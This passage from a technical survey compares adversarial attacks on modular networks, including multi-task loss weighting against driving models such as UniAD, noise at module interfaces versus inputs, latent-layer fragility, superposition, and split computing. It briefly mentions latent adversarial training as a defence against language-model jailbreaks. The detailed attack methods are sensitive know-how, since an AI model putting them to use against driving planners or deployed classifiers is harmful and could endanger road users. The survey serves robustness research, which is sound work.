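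A standard method from multi-objective optimisation did worse than equal weights, at 25.16%. It chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, which in principle gives a direction that raises every loss. In the two-entry example above, it would weight the planning loss at twice the motion loss, the only weighting in the table that raises both. But when one loss has a much shorter gradient than the rest, the method puts most of the weight on that loss. EfficientNet received 53% of the weight on average, and the attack fooled it 56% of the time, compared with 37% for GoogLeNet.

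Bui and colleagues fixed this by shifting weight from models that the noise already fools to those it does not. Success against all four rose to 38.01%. The finding may not carry over to driving, because four classifiers with the same task probably have more similar gradients than a tracker and a planner do. Their method also requires a test for whether an attack on each task has succeeded. A planner outputs a path, which can't be checked for a wrong label, so the attacker would have to set a threshold such as a predicted collision.

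*UniAda* applies a similar idea to driving models that output steering and acceleration. The attack builds one noise pattern for a whole video, and its losses fall as the predictions move further in the attacker's chosen direction. At each step it compares how far each loss has fallen and gives more influence to the lagging objective. Suppose steering is lagging, with its loss at 0.9 of its starting value and the acceleration loss at 0.6. Dividing these by their mean of 0.75 gives 1.2 and 0.8, and raising the results to the power 10 gives about 6.2 and 0.11. The method multiplies each of these by the average length of the weighted gradients to get target lengths for the two gradients, then adjusts the weights to bring the gradients closer to those lengths.

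The table shows the average error that each attack caused on three driving models, over seven videos per model. The single-loss attacks used the same algorithm with only the steering or only the acceleration objective.

| Model | Output | Single loss | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Steering | 23.7° | 22.2° | 29.2° |
| CILRS | Speed | 19.5 km/h | 21.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h |
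| CILR | Steering | not tested | 22.6° | 25.6° |
| CILR | Speed | not tested | 17.4 km/h | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Steering | 3.26° | 3.08° | 3.54° |
| MotionTransformer | Speed | 9.82 km/h | 1.13 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

On MotionTransformer, adding the steering objective with equal weights weakened the attack on speed, cutting the speed error from 9.82 to 1.13 km/h. In three of the seven videos, the noise changed the speed in the wrong direction. Adaptive weights brought the speed error back to slightly above 9.82 km/h.

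Surprisingly, the adaptive attack also beat each single-loss attack at its own objective. The best possible noise for the steering loss alone must achieve a steering loss at least as low as any noise optimized for both objectives. Either the single-loss search settled on suboptimal noise and the second objective helped it find better noise, or the steering loss is an imperfect proxy for the average steering error. *UniAda* suggests that useful patterns for the two objectives complement each other. The result doesn't show that joint objectives are better in general.

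Attacks on multi-task networks, in which one shared network feeds several task-specific branches, face the same balancing problem. *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called dynamic gradient balancing, which maximises the average relative change in the losses, so a rise from 0.5 to 1 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 20. This stops a task from dominating merely because its loss uses larger numbers. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), describes how the method approximates the solution by recasting the problem as an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers.

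*Robust Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks Using Min-Max Optimization* updates the loss weights during the attack to focus on the task that the noise has damaged least. This makes sense if the attacker needs every task to fail. In UniAD, however, it could waste effort on a robust module, such as mapping, whose failure may do little further damage to the plan.

Some attackers instead want to ruin one task and leave the rest intact so that nobody notices. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) does this by modelling how the tasks affect one another. An attacker at an interface could get much of the same effect just by choosing where to add the noise. For example, noise added between UniAD's motion and planning modules doesn't change the current frame's tracking, map or forecasts, because UniAD has already computed them.

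### Losses inside more than one module

An attacker can define losses on features inside the modules as well as on their outputs. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect photographs from software that turns a picture of a person into a fake video. Such software has an encoder that compresses the photograph into features and a denoiser that uses those features to turn random noise into video frames over many steps. *Anti-I2V* adds protective noise to the photograph, so it is an input-level attack, but its loss covers both modules.

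One part of Vu and colleagues' objective pulls the features in the denoiser's last three layers towards those in its third layer, which contain almost no information about the content of the scene. Another part pulls the features inside both the encoder and the denoiser towards those of an unrelated picture. The objective also includes two measures of image similarity and a term that raises the generator's own training loss, and it uses no adaptive weights.

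With a noise budget of 16/255, the protection reduced the similarity between the face in the generated video and the original face from 0.721 to 0.448 on CogVideoX, while the best rival method reduced it to 0.554. On DynamiCrafter, similarity fell from 0.528 to 0.151 with the protection and to 0.262 with the best rival. On Open-Sora, it fell from 0.598 to 0.461 with the protection and to 0.493 with the best rival.

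It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the choice of losses, because Vu and colleagues also changed the form of the noise, adjusting colour channels and low spatial frequencies instead of raw pixel values. On a subset of 200 videos, the same losses with ordinary pixel noise gave a match of 0.55 on CogVideoX, about the same as the best competing method's score on the full set. The colour and frequency noise gave 0.46. The form of the noise may therefore explain more of the improvement than the losses on both modules do.

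### Are models with more tasks harder to attack?

If noise that harms one task often spares another, a model with many tasks might be harder to attack. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, make this argument formally. For small noise, they measure vulnerability by the length of the gradient of the average loss over M tasks. When the tasks' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, their theorem simplifies to

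vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

For five uncorrelated tasks, the vulnerability is 0.45 times that of one task. The factor rises to 0.72 with a correlation of 0.4, and with a correlation of 1 the extra tasks make no difference.

The theorem assumes that the gradients have the same distribution and average to zero. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that training has converged, but convergence concerns gradients with respect to the model's weights, while the theorem is about gradients with respect to the input. The result also concerns the average damage over all tasks, so it offers no protection to a planner when the attacker targets only L_plan. Mao and colleagues themselves say that an attack on a single task harms that task more than a joint attack would.

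Their experiments support the broader claim that training on several tasks also protects each one individually. On street and indoor scenes, this training improved segmentation (labeling every pixel by object type) by up to 7 percentage points when attacks targeted all tasks and up to 6 when they targeted only the main task.

Later research has weakened the claim. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding tasks blindly, or reweighting them, gives "a false sense of robustness". Robustness depended on how vulnerable each added task was, and the gains from reweighting disappeared when the attack adapted its weights. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* found that sharing more of a network between related tasks can improve accuracy and efficiency, but can also make attacks designed for one task more harmful to the others. Well-chosen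 tasks may still help. *GAT* (2023) combined selected extra tasks with adversarial training and raised a robustness score on chest X-rays from 50% to 83%.

In driving, Jiang and colleagues argue that UniAD's five tasks make it more robust than ST-P3 because its modules can compensate for one another's errors. They report that planning error rose by an average of about 58% for UniAD and 82% for ST-P3. Those averages include natural corruptions such as blur, fog and sensor noise, which raised the error by 20% for UniAD and 91% for ST-P3. For the five image attacks alone, the figures in their tables give an average increase of 71% for UniAD and 42% for ST-P3. Including the module-wise attack brings the averages to 84% and 76%, although ST-P3's error then rises more in metres. The two models also differ in much more than their number of tasks. The benchmark therefore supports the view that UniAD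 copes better with bad weather and poor images, but not that its extra tasks protect it from a deliberate attack.

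## Why can noise at an interface do more damage than noise in the input?

On UniAD, noise on the tracking features hurt the driving plan more than noise on the camera images did, even though every module depends on those images. Six mechanisms could make interface noise more damaging than input noise. Several may operate at once, so the table pairs each mechanism with an experiment that would help isolate it.

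| Mechanism | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Upstream modules shrink input noise before it reaches the interface | The advantage disappears when the attacker may change each feature only as much as input noise does |
| Interface noise creates features that no permitted input can produce | The attacker searches for an input that yields the damaging features, and the damage disappears at the closest match |
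| The gradient passes through fewer modules | The gap closes when the input attack gets more steps, more restarts or a search that needs no gradients |
| Errors accumulate downstream | The relative error grows with each module that the noise passes through |
| Later modules never trained on corrupted features | Retraining only those modules on noisy features reduces the damage |
| Features are continuous, while a raw input such as text is discrete | A much longer search finds text that does as much damage |

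### When skipping a module helps the attacker

The effect of skipping upstream modules is easy to calculate when both parts of the pipeline are linear. Let G(x) = Ax be the module before the interface and H(z) = w·z the module after it, with

A = diag(0.1, 2) and w = (1, 0.1).

G multiplies the first input number by 0.1 and the second by 2. H adds the first feature to a tenth of the second. The attacker wants to raise the output and may change each number by at most 0.2.

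The most damaging input noise is (0.2, 0.2). G turns it into a feature change of (0.02, 0.4), which moves the output by 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. The same noise added at the interface moves the output by 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. The difference arises because the output depends mostly on the first feature, and G shrinks noise in that feature to a tenth of its size.

If A is instead diag(10, 2), the input noise changes the features by (2, 0.4) and the output by 2.04. The interface attack still changes the output by 0.22, because it bypasses G and so misses this G's tenfold amplification.

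For any A and w, input noise δ moves the output by w·Aδ, which equals (Aᵀw)·δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε_x, the attacker does best by giving each entry of δ the size ε_x and the sign of the matching entry of Aᵀw. The output then moves by ε_x‖Aᵀw‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm. With a budget of ε_z at the interface, the output moves by at most ε_z‖w‖₁. Interface noise therefore does more damage exactly when

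ε_z‖w‖₁ > ε_x‖Aᵀw‖₁.

In the example, the input and interface noise budgets are equal and ‖w‖₁ is 1.1. When A = diag(0.1, 2), ‖Aᵀw‖₁ is 0.3, so noise at the interface can do more damage than noise in the input. When A = diag(10, 2), ‖Aᵀw‖₁ is 10.2, so noise in the input can do more.

The same comparison holds approximately for small noise in a neural network. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features takes the place of w, and the gradient with respect to the input takes the place of Aᵀw, so one backward pass gives both norms. Because the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of all entries, an interface with very many values can be a good target even if the loss depends only weakly on each of them.

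The result also depends on what counts as an equal budget. Take A = diag(0.1, 2) again, with x = (1, 1), so that the clean features are (0.1, 2), and suppose the attacker can change each number by up to 20%. At the input, this allows noise of (0.2, 0.2), which moves the output by 0.06 as before. At the interface, it allows noise of (0.02, 0.4), which moves the output by 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, so the interface attacker no longer has an advantage. With A = diag(10, 2), both attacks move the output by 2.04, so the input attacker's advantage disappears too. This happens because a diagonal matrix only rescales each number, and a percentage budget scales by the same factor.

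Real modules also mix their inputs, so equal percentage budgets no longer guarantee equal damage. Suppose each attacker can change values by up to 20%, G copies one sensor reading of 1 into two features, and H outputs the difference between them. Input noise changes both copies equally, so the output stays at 0. An attacker at the interface can set the copies to 1.2 and 0.8, which moves the output by 0.4. Input noise does more damage if G instead subtracts a reading of 0.9 from a reading of 1. Its single feature is then 0.1, which an input attacker can change by 0.38 but an interface attacker by only 0.02.

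### Features that no permitted input can produce

The reachable set contains every interface value that an allowed change to the input can produce:

R(x) = {G(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_x}.

For A = diag(0.1, 2), x = (1, 1) and a budget of 0.2 at either place, the attacker can obtain these values:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 0.1 | 2 |
| With input noise (the reachable set) | 0.08 to 0.12 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
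| With interface noise | −0.1 to 0.3 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

Neither range of features contains the other, so the stronger attack depends on which feature H uses more. With A = diag(10, 2), however, input noise can move the first feature anywhere from 8 to 12 and the second from 1.6 to 2.4, while interface noise covers only 9.8 to 10.2 and 1.8 to 2.2. An input attacker can then produce every set of features that an interface attacker could, so the best input attack does at least as much damage for any H, linear or not. Likewise, the best interface attack does at least as much damage when interface noise can produce every set of features that input noise can.

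The copied sensor readings are an extreme case, because no amount of input noise can make them differ. Something similar could happen in UniAD, where an interface attacker can corrupt the tracking features without changing the map features. This is harder to do with image noise because both sets of features come from the same images.

Language models provide clearer evidence of unreachable features. Such a model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding, which is a list of learned numbers. At each position, text can therefore produce only as many embeddings as there are tokens in the vocabulary. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tests an attack that optimises embeddings directly and then replaces each one with the embedding of the nearest token. The attack consistently fails after the replacement, because the nearest token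 is often further away than the attack can tolerate. Some other text might still do the same harm, since the nearest token is not necessarily the most damaging one.

### Searches that are easier at the interface

An input attack can fail because no damaging input exists or because the search did not find one. The search is hard for text because a ten-token phrase from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible values, and PGD cannot take a small step from one token towards another. *TIGER* (2026) describes the same obstacle in reconstructing private training text from a model's gradients, where methods that optimise the input directly have worked especially well for images but often scale poorly to large language models. An attacker who writes to a continuous interface avoids this problem because PGD can take small steps there.

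Images are already continuous, so for them the concern is the longer gradient path through the upstream modules. This path hurts PGD when the modules make the gradient zero, noisy or misleading. Length alone does little harm, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Even if the modules shrink every entry a thousandfold, the step stays the same.

Published image attacks often miss damaging inputs for this kind of reason. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients, into AutoAttack. They tested it on 49 defended classifiers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. On one classifier with a reported accuracy of 52.4%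 under attack, two attacks based on PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, while random search reduced it to 20.44%. Comparing PGD on this classifier's pixels with PGD on its later features could have made the pixels look much safer than they were.

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) kept the noise in the pixels but changed the gradient path. They trained a small extra classifier on the features of one intermediate layer and ran PGD to raise only that classifier's loss, so the gradient did not pass through the later layers. They tested seven defences reported to be highly robust to ordinary PGD. Noise aimed at early layers often damaged the final output badly. Ordinary PGD had missed these damaging inputs, even though they were within the pixel budget.

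The extra classifier changed the loss as well as the path, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the path's length. Attacks that don't target the features can also expose weaknesses in these defences. Croce and Hein used only the final output and cut the accuracy of feature scattering, one of the seven defences, from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%.

### Hardened classifiers with fragile hidden layers

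During ordinary training, a later module receives only features that upstream modules compute from real data, so it may respond badly to features that no real scene produces. Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbations chosen to raise its loss, usually perturbs the input, but it might also make the later layers more robust as a side effect.

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, tested this on image classifiers hardened with Mądry and colleagues' method. Each classifier is a single network, so the boundary between two layers stands in for an interface. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the hardened classifier correctly labelled 87% of clean images and about 47% of images under ten-step PGD with a pixel budget of 8/255.

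When Kumari and colleagues ran PGD on the hidden features instead of the pixels, accuracy fell lower than under the pixel attack. It generally fell further as they attacked deeper layers, then recovered somewhat in the last layers. They plot the accuracy for each layer without giving exact numbers, but report the same trend on every dataset.

The size of the gap depends on their feature budget. For each layer i, they measured the largest change that the pixel attack caused in any one feature, averaged it over the test images, and set the budget in proportion:

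ε_i ∝ mean ‖G_i(x) − G_i(x_adv)‖∞,

where G_i is the network up to that layer and x_adv is the attacked image. This takes the scale of the features into account, but it is generous. In the linear example with A = diag(0.1, 2), the input attack changes the features by 0.02 and 0.4. With a proportionality constant of 1, the rule would let the interface attacker change both by 0.4, which would move the output by 0.44 instead of 0.06. On a typical image, this budget would also include the features that the pixel attack produced, so a hidden-layer attacker could do at least as much damage by copying them. Some of the fragility may therefore come from the budget rule.

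Kumari and colleagues also estimated Lipschitz constants, which limit how far a function's output can move per unit of change in its input. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants for its two parts, so a network is robust if both parts are, but it can also be robust when one part is fragile. Adversarial training lowered the estimate for the whole network, but they found no such pattern in the later parts alone. This would be expected if the early layers learned to shrink pixel noise while the later ones stayed about as sensitive as before. The difference is the best evidence in their paper that skipping the early layers helps an attacker.

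#### Turning hidden fragility into pixel noise

Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack tries to exploit the fragile layers from the input. It repeats two steps:

1. Find noise at a hidden layer that makes the later layers give a wrong label.
2. Find pixel noise, within the pixel budget, that brings that layer's features as close as possible to the noisy ones.

The table shows the hardened classifiers' accuracy under each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

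| Dataset | PGD on the pixels | Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.52% | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% | 47.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% | 22.87% |

The Latent Attack did slightly better than PGD on MNIST and about the same on the other two datasets. It worked best on the first or second layer tested, near the input, although deeper layers were generally more fragile. The most natural explanation is that most of the damaging features lie outside the reachable set, but a poor search in the attack's second step could also explain this. Yu and colleagues later showed that pixel noise can exploit the hidden layers of at least some defended models.

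*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) followed up the finding with a network that generates adversarial images from the target's hidden features, whereas the earlier AdvGAN had used the image itself. The success rate rose from 13.94% to 43.2% against a classifier trained on iterative gradient-sign noise, but only from 20.75% to 23.54% against the same architecture with another form of adversarial training. These results show that features can help a generator, but they don't measure how fragile an interface is, because the noise still entered through the pixels.

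#### Retraining on noisy features

Kumari and colleagues then fine-tuned the hardened classifiers with latent adversarial training. This method runs PGD once on the pixels and once on the features at a chosen layer, then trains the network to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. On CIFAR-10, the best weights were 0.2 for the pixel loss and 0.8 for the feature loss. They compared the method with further training on pixel noise alone, and with training that used random feature noise instead of PGD noise. The table gives accuracy under PGD on the pixels after one to five extra passes through the data.

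| Dataset | Pixel noise only | With random feature noise | With PGD feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller, but still present, in a stronger test by Croce and Hein. In that test, the retrained model scored 49.12% and Mądry and colleagues' original model scored 44.04%. Kumari and colleagues had reported 53.04% for the retrained model under 100-step PGD.

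These gains are consistent with the idea that later layers fail on features absent from their training, but they don't isolate that cause, because the retraining adjusted the whole network and the tests used pixel noise. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) tested the idea more directly in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* by retraining selected parts of image classifiers. Retraining only the later layers did not make the classifiers robust. Attacked images produced early features that differed statistically from those of clean images, and the later layers could not classify them consistently. The main weakness in these networks was in the early layers, which an interface attacker would bypass.

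Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* that adversarial training on pixels leaves hidden layers exposed because the training noise is too narrow, since the attacker in training always follows the output loss. They examined a ResNet-18 classifier hardened with four different methods. At every layer and every PGD step, the noise moved the features on average in a direction similar to the gradient of the output loss. This would mean that the later layers rarely train on features corrupted in other ways, but the evidence is suggestive at most, because an average similarity above zero leaves room for a lot of variety. Most interface attacks described so far also follow the output loss, and for those attacks the size of the feature noise may matter more than its direction.

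*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) shows that this kind of retraining, when it uses single-step feature noise, implicitly penalises the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the features. In the linear example, that norm corresponds to ‖w‖₁, which sets how much damage small interface noise can do.

Later researchers applied latent adversarial training to language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes adding the noise after the early layers to expose failures for which the trainer has no example prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the training attack runs 16 steps of PGD on hidden states with an L2 budget of 6.0. Neither method restricts the noise to features that some text could produce. This suits a defender who wants to cover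 unknown attacks, but damage from such noise cannot show how dangerous real prompts are.

### Overlapping concepts and errors that grow

Two recent studies trace adversarial examples to the way networks store information. Through superposition, a layer can represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers in this field call these concepts "features", a word that can also mean the raw numbers at an interface.

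When the directions that represent two concepts overlap, activating one changes the reading for the other. Suppose one concept's direction overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 others. Activating one of the 40 by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the first concept's reading, which the network can learn to ignore, but activating all 40 by 0.1 adds 0.2. Natural inputs rarely activate so many overlapping concepts together, but an attacker can choose noise that does.

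Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that represent 100 concepts with only 20 numbers. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could not control superposition directly, so they counted active concepts using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a layer's numbers as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. The table gives the averages over 100,000 images for clean images, single-step noise (FGSM) and PGD noise.

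| Stage of ResNet18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

Gorton and Lewis argue that interference compounds because concepts wrongly activated at one layer become part of the next layer's input. The PGD counts fit this account, but the FGSM counts do not, since images with this single-step noise activated 28% more concepts than clean images at the first stage and only 2% more at the last. Errors can therefore fade as they pass through a network, and they seem to grow mainly when the attacker has tuned the noise to later layers. PGD tunes its noise to change the output, so a large disturbance near the output is unsurprising. The number of active concepts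 also does not directly measure damage.

Other experiments found that the growth is uneven. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a simple classifier on the features at each layer of a larger network, ResNet152. Attacked images barely reduced these classifiers' accuracy except at the last few layers. Before those layers, the features still resembled the original class. When Yu and colleagues designed pixel noise to disrupt the 17th convolutional layer of another network, the features became increasingly scrambled in the layers after it. Where errors build up evidently depends on the attacker's choice of loss.

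Error accumulation makes an interface more vulnerable than the input only if something upstream shrinks the input noise first. Input noise passes through the same downstream modules as interface noise, and through the upstream modules as well, so if every module amplified errors, the input would be the best place to attack. Accumulation does help explain why small interface noise can ruin a plan.

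Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the theory exact for a small linear classifier. It compresses an input x into a short list of numbers, W_e x, and scores each class c with a vector w_c. To push the answer from class j to class k under an L2 budget, the best input noise points along

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

This noise is Aᵀw from the linear example, with w replaced by the difference between two classes' vectors. PGD found almost the same noise, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the compressed list had two numbers, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In image classifiers with an added bottleneck, the overlap between class vectors helped predict how an attack would affect unrelated classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition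 is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

Both studies add noise to the input, so they provide only indirect evidence about interfaces. The linear classifier allows a direct comparison, although Stevinson and colleagues did not run one. Input noise of L2 size ε can change the gap between two class scores by at most ε‖W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖₂, while noise of the same size added to the compressed numbers can change it by up to ε‖w_k − w_j‖₂. Which is larger depends on W_e, just as it depended on A.

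An interface attack may not need superposition. When Stevinson and colleagues used as many compressed numbers as classes, the overlap disappeared and all 1,000 attempted input attacks failed. In their task, the true class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so any input noise that changed the prediction also changed the correct answer. Large enough noise added to the compressed numbers would still cause an error, because it would change the prediction without changing the input or its correct answer.

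## When is the input the weaker point, and are the comparisons fair?

Noise on the tracking features hurt UniAD's driving plan more than image noise did. In ordinary image classifiers, however, image noise has done more harm than feature noise, and the largest set of tests showing this comes from split computing.

Split computing divides one neural network between two machines. For example, a phone runs the first layers and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. The phone does less work, and the server never receives the photograph. Engineers often end the phone's part with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses the features before the phone sends them. This interface crosses a communications network, where an outsider may be able to read or change the features. Reading them is already a problem. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs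 the original images from the features after training on fewer than 4,096 examples.

In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an outsider changes the latent representations. They tested six architectures (VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without a bottleneck) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifiers labelled correctly. Of the ten attacks, four use gradients, three use only the output scores, and three use only the predicted label.

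Attacks on the image and attacks on the features had the same numerical budget ε, which limits the mean squared change for the L2 attacks. With ε = 0.01, all ten attacks on ResNet152 with a bottleneck succeeded more often on the image than on the features, with an average success rate 57% higher. With ε = 0.003, three of the attacks, including PGD, did better on the image for all six architectures.

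### Deeper features, fewer successes

Zhang and colleagues then varied where they split the network. VGG16 and ResNet152 each have five blocks of layers, and the table gives the success rate of PGD on the image and on the features output by the first, third and last blocks.

| Model | ε | Image | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
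| | 0.006 | 99.3% | 81.6% | 50.1% | 12.4% |
| | 0.009 | 99.8% | 93.7% | 71.5% | 19.4% |
| | 0.012 | 99.7% | 96.9% | 87.2% | 27.5% |
| | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| | 0.006 | 96.9% | 90.5% | 76.7% | 3.4% |
| | 0.009 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 4.9% |
| | 0.012 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

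The differences are large at the smallest budget. On ResNet152, most of them disappear as the budget grows, partly because success rates cannot exceed 100%. At a budget of 0.012, PGD succeeds exactly as often after the first block as on the image. The last block stays hard to attack at every budget.

The gap persists longer under Square Attack, a random search that uses only output scores. At 0.015, the attack succeeded on 94.7% of images when applied to ResNet152's input, and on 68.8%, 21.9% and 0.7% at the three successive cuts.

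These classifiers are very fragile to pixel changes. On images scaled from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.003 lets each pixel change by less than one brightness level out of 255. Kumari and colleagues found that in hardened classifiers, the hidden layers were weaker than the input. The two results are compatible because hardening works mainly against pixel noise, and because Kumari and colleagues fitted the budget to each layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same budget at every layer.

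### What the bottleneck does

Attacks on ResNet152's features succeeded less often when the network had a 12-channel bottleneck, which lowered validation accuracy only slightly, from 78.31% to 77.47%. Narrowing the bottleneck to 3 channels cut accuracy to 70.01%, and most attacks did better against this version than against the 12-channel one.

Zhang and colleagues also compared six ways of compressing ResNet50's features, using Square Attack and Triangle Attack (which uses only predicted labels) with ε = 0.05. For the four methods that train a bottleneck, success was on average 79% higher at the image than at the features under Square Attack, and 87% higher under Triangle Attack. For the other two, JPEG-style compression and rounding to fewer bits, which have no bottleneck layer, it was 56% higher at the image under Square Attack and only 0.25% higher under Triangle Attack.

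Zhang and colleagues left out gradient attacks because compression can hide the gradient. The two remaining attacks both search in a space with few dimensions, which they say makes it hard to find effective noise in compressed features. Some of the bottleneck's apparent strength may therefore come from the limits of these searches.

The theorem meant to explain the bottleneck results treats the information that survives an attack as an ideal amount minus a penalty that grows with the size of the feature space. A narrow bottleneck shrinks the penalty, but one that is too narrow also lowers the ideal amount. The penalty comes from a known limit on the error in estimating information from a finite random sample. The proof assumes, without argument, that an attack pushes the network to the lower end of the range this limit allows, so the theorem is better read as a plausible account of the trade-off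 than as a derivation of it.

### The theorem about equal distortion

According to a second theorem, an attack on the features is no more effective than an attack on the image when both cause the same information distortion.

The proof uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. Let Y be the correct label, X the clean image and T its features. An image attack turns X into X_adv, which yields features T′. A feature attack leaves X unchanged and replaces T with T_adv.

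1. Processing cannot create information about the label, so I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T).
2. Define distortion as the information about the label that disappears between image and features. For the feature attack, this is I(Y;X) − I(Y;T_adv).
3. For the image attack, the proof measures the loss from the attacked image, I(Y;X_adv) − I(Y;T′).
4. Set the two distortions equal and rearrange: I(Y;T_adv) − I(Y;T′) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X_adv).
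5. The attacker made X_adv out of X, so by the first step the right-hand side cannot be negative. Hence I(Y;T_adv) ≥ I(Y;T′).

The algebra is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the third step. Suppose a clean image carries 3 bits about its label and each attack has a distortion of 0.5 bits. The feature attack leaves 2.5 bits. If the image noise has already destroyed 0.2 bits before the first layer runs, the attacked image carries 2.8 bits and its features carry 2.3. The image attack therefore removes 0.2 bits more than the feature attack, which is exactly the loss that the definition of distortion leaves out. If both losses are measured from the clean image, equal distortion leaves equal information, and neither attack has an advantage.

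A second difficulty is that a feature can preserve information about the label and still lead to a wrong answer. For example, if a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker could flip its sign every time. The flipped feature would still reveal the label perfectly, but the server, which has not changed, would get every picture wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried to connect the theorem to measurements on a small network trained on MNIST. They ran PGD on the image and on the output of the second convolutional layer, and estimated I(Y;T) with five estimators. At ε = 0.10, accuracy fell to 1.22% under the image attack and 20.58% under the feature attack. At every budget, all five estimates of I(Y;T) were at least as high after the feature attack as after the image attack.

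That test uses equal ε, whereas the theorem assumes equal distortion. The paper's figures allow a rough comparison at equal distortion, between an image attack and a feature attack that left nearly the same estimated information.

| Estimator | Information left, image attack | Accuracy | Information left, feature attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 1.62 | 31.6% | 1.62 | 20.6% |
| NWJ | 1.10 | 88.8% | 1.12 | 68.0% |
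| DoE | 23.82 | 88.8% | 24.06 | 68.0% |
| CPC | 2.11 | 78.6% | 2.12 | 80.0% |
| CLUB | 9.19 | 31.6% | 9.16 | 52.3% |

The feature attack now does more harm according to three of the estimators. The two attacks are about even under CPC, and the original order holds only under CLUB. The estimates are too crude to establish that the feature attack is more harmful. A ten-class label carries at most about 2.3 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), and the values from DoE and CLUB, which estimate upper limits, far exceed that. But the image attack's clear advantage in this experiment depends on matching the attacks by ε.

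### Why the same ε means different things

The same perturbation bound ε at two layers does not allow directly comparable changes, because a network's features have no fixed unit. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so scaling its input by a positive constant scales its output by the same constant.

Suppose a small network computes 3 · ReLU(2x). For x = 1, the feature is 2 and the output is 6, and noise of 0.1 on the feature moves the output by 0.3. Multiplying the first weight by 100 and dividing the second by 100 gives 0.03 · ReLU(200x), which has the same output for every input, attacked or not. But noise of 0.1 on the feature now moves the output by only 0.003, so the interface looks a hundred times more robust.

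In the linear example from the previous section, this rescaling divides ‖w‖₁ by the constant and leaves ‖Aᵀw‖₁ unchanged, so for any fixed pair of budgets it can change whether the input or the interface is the weaker point.

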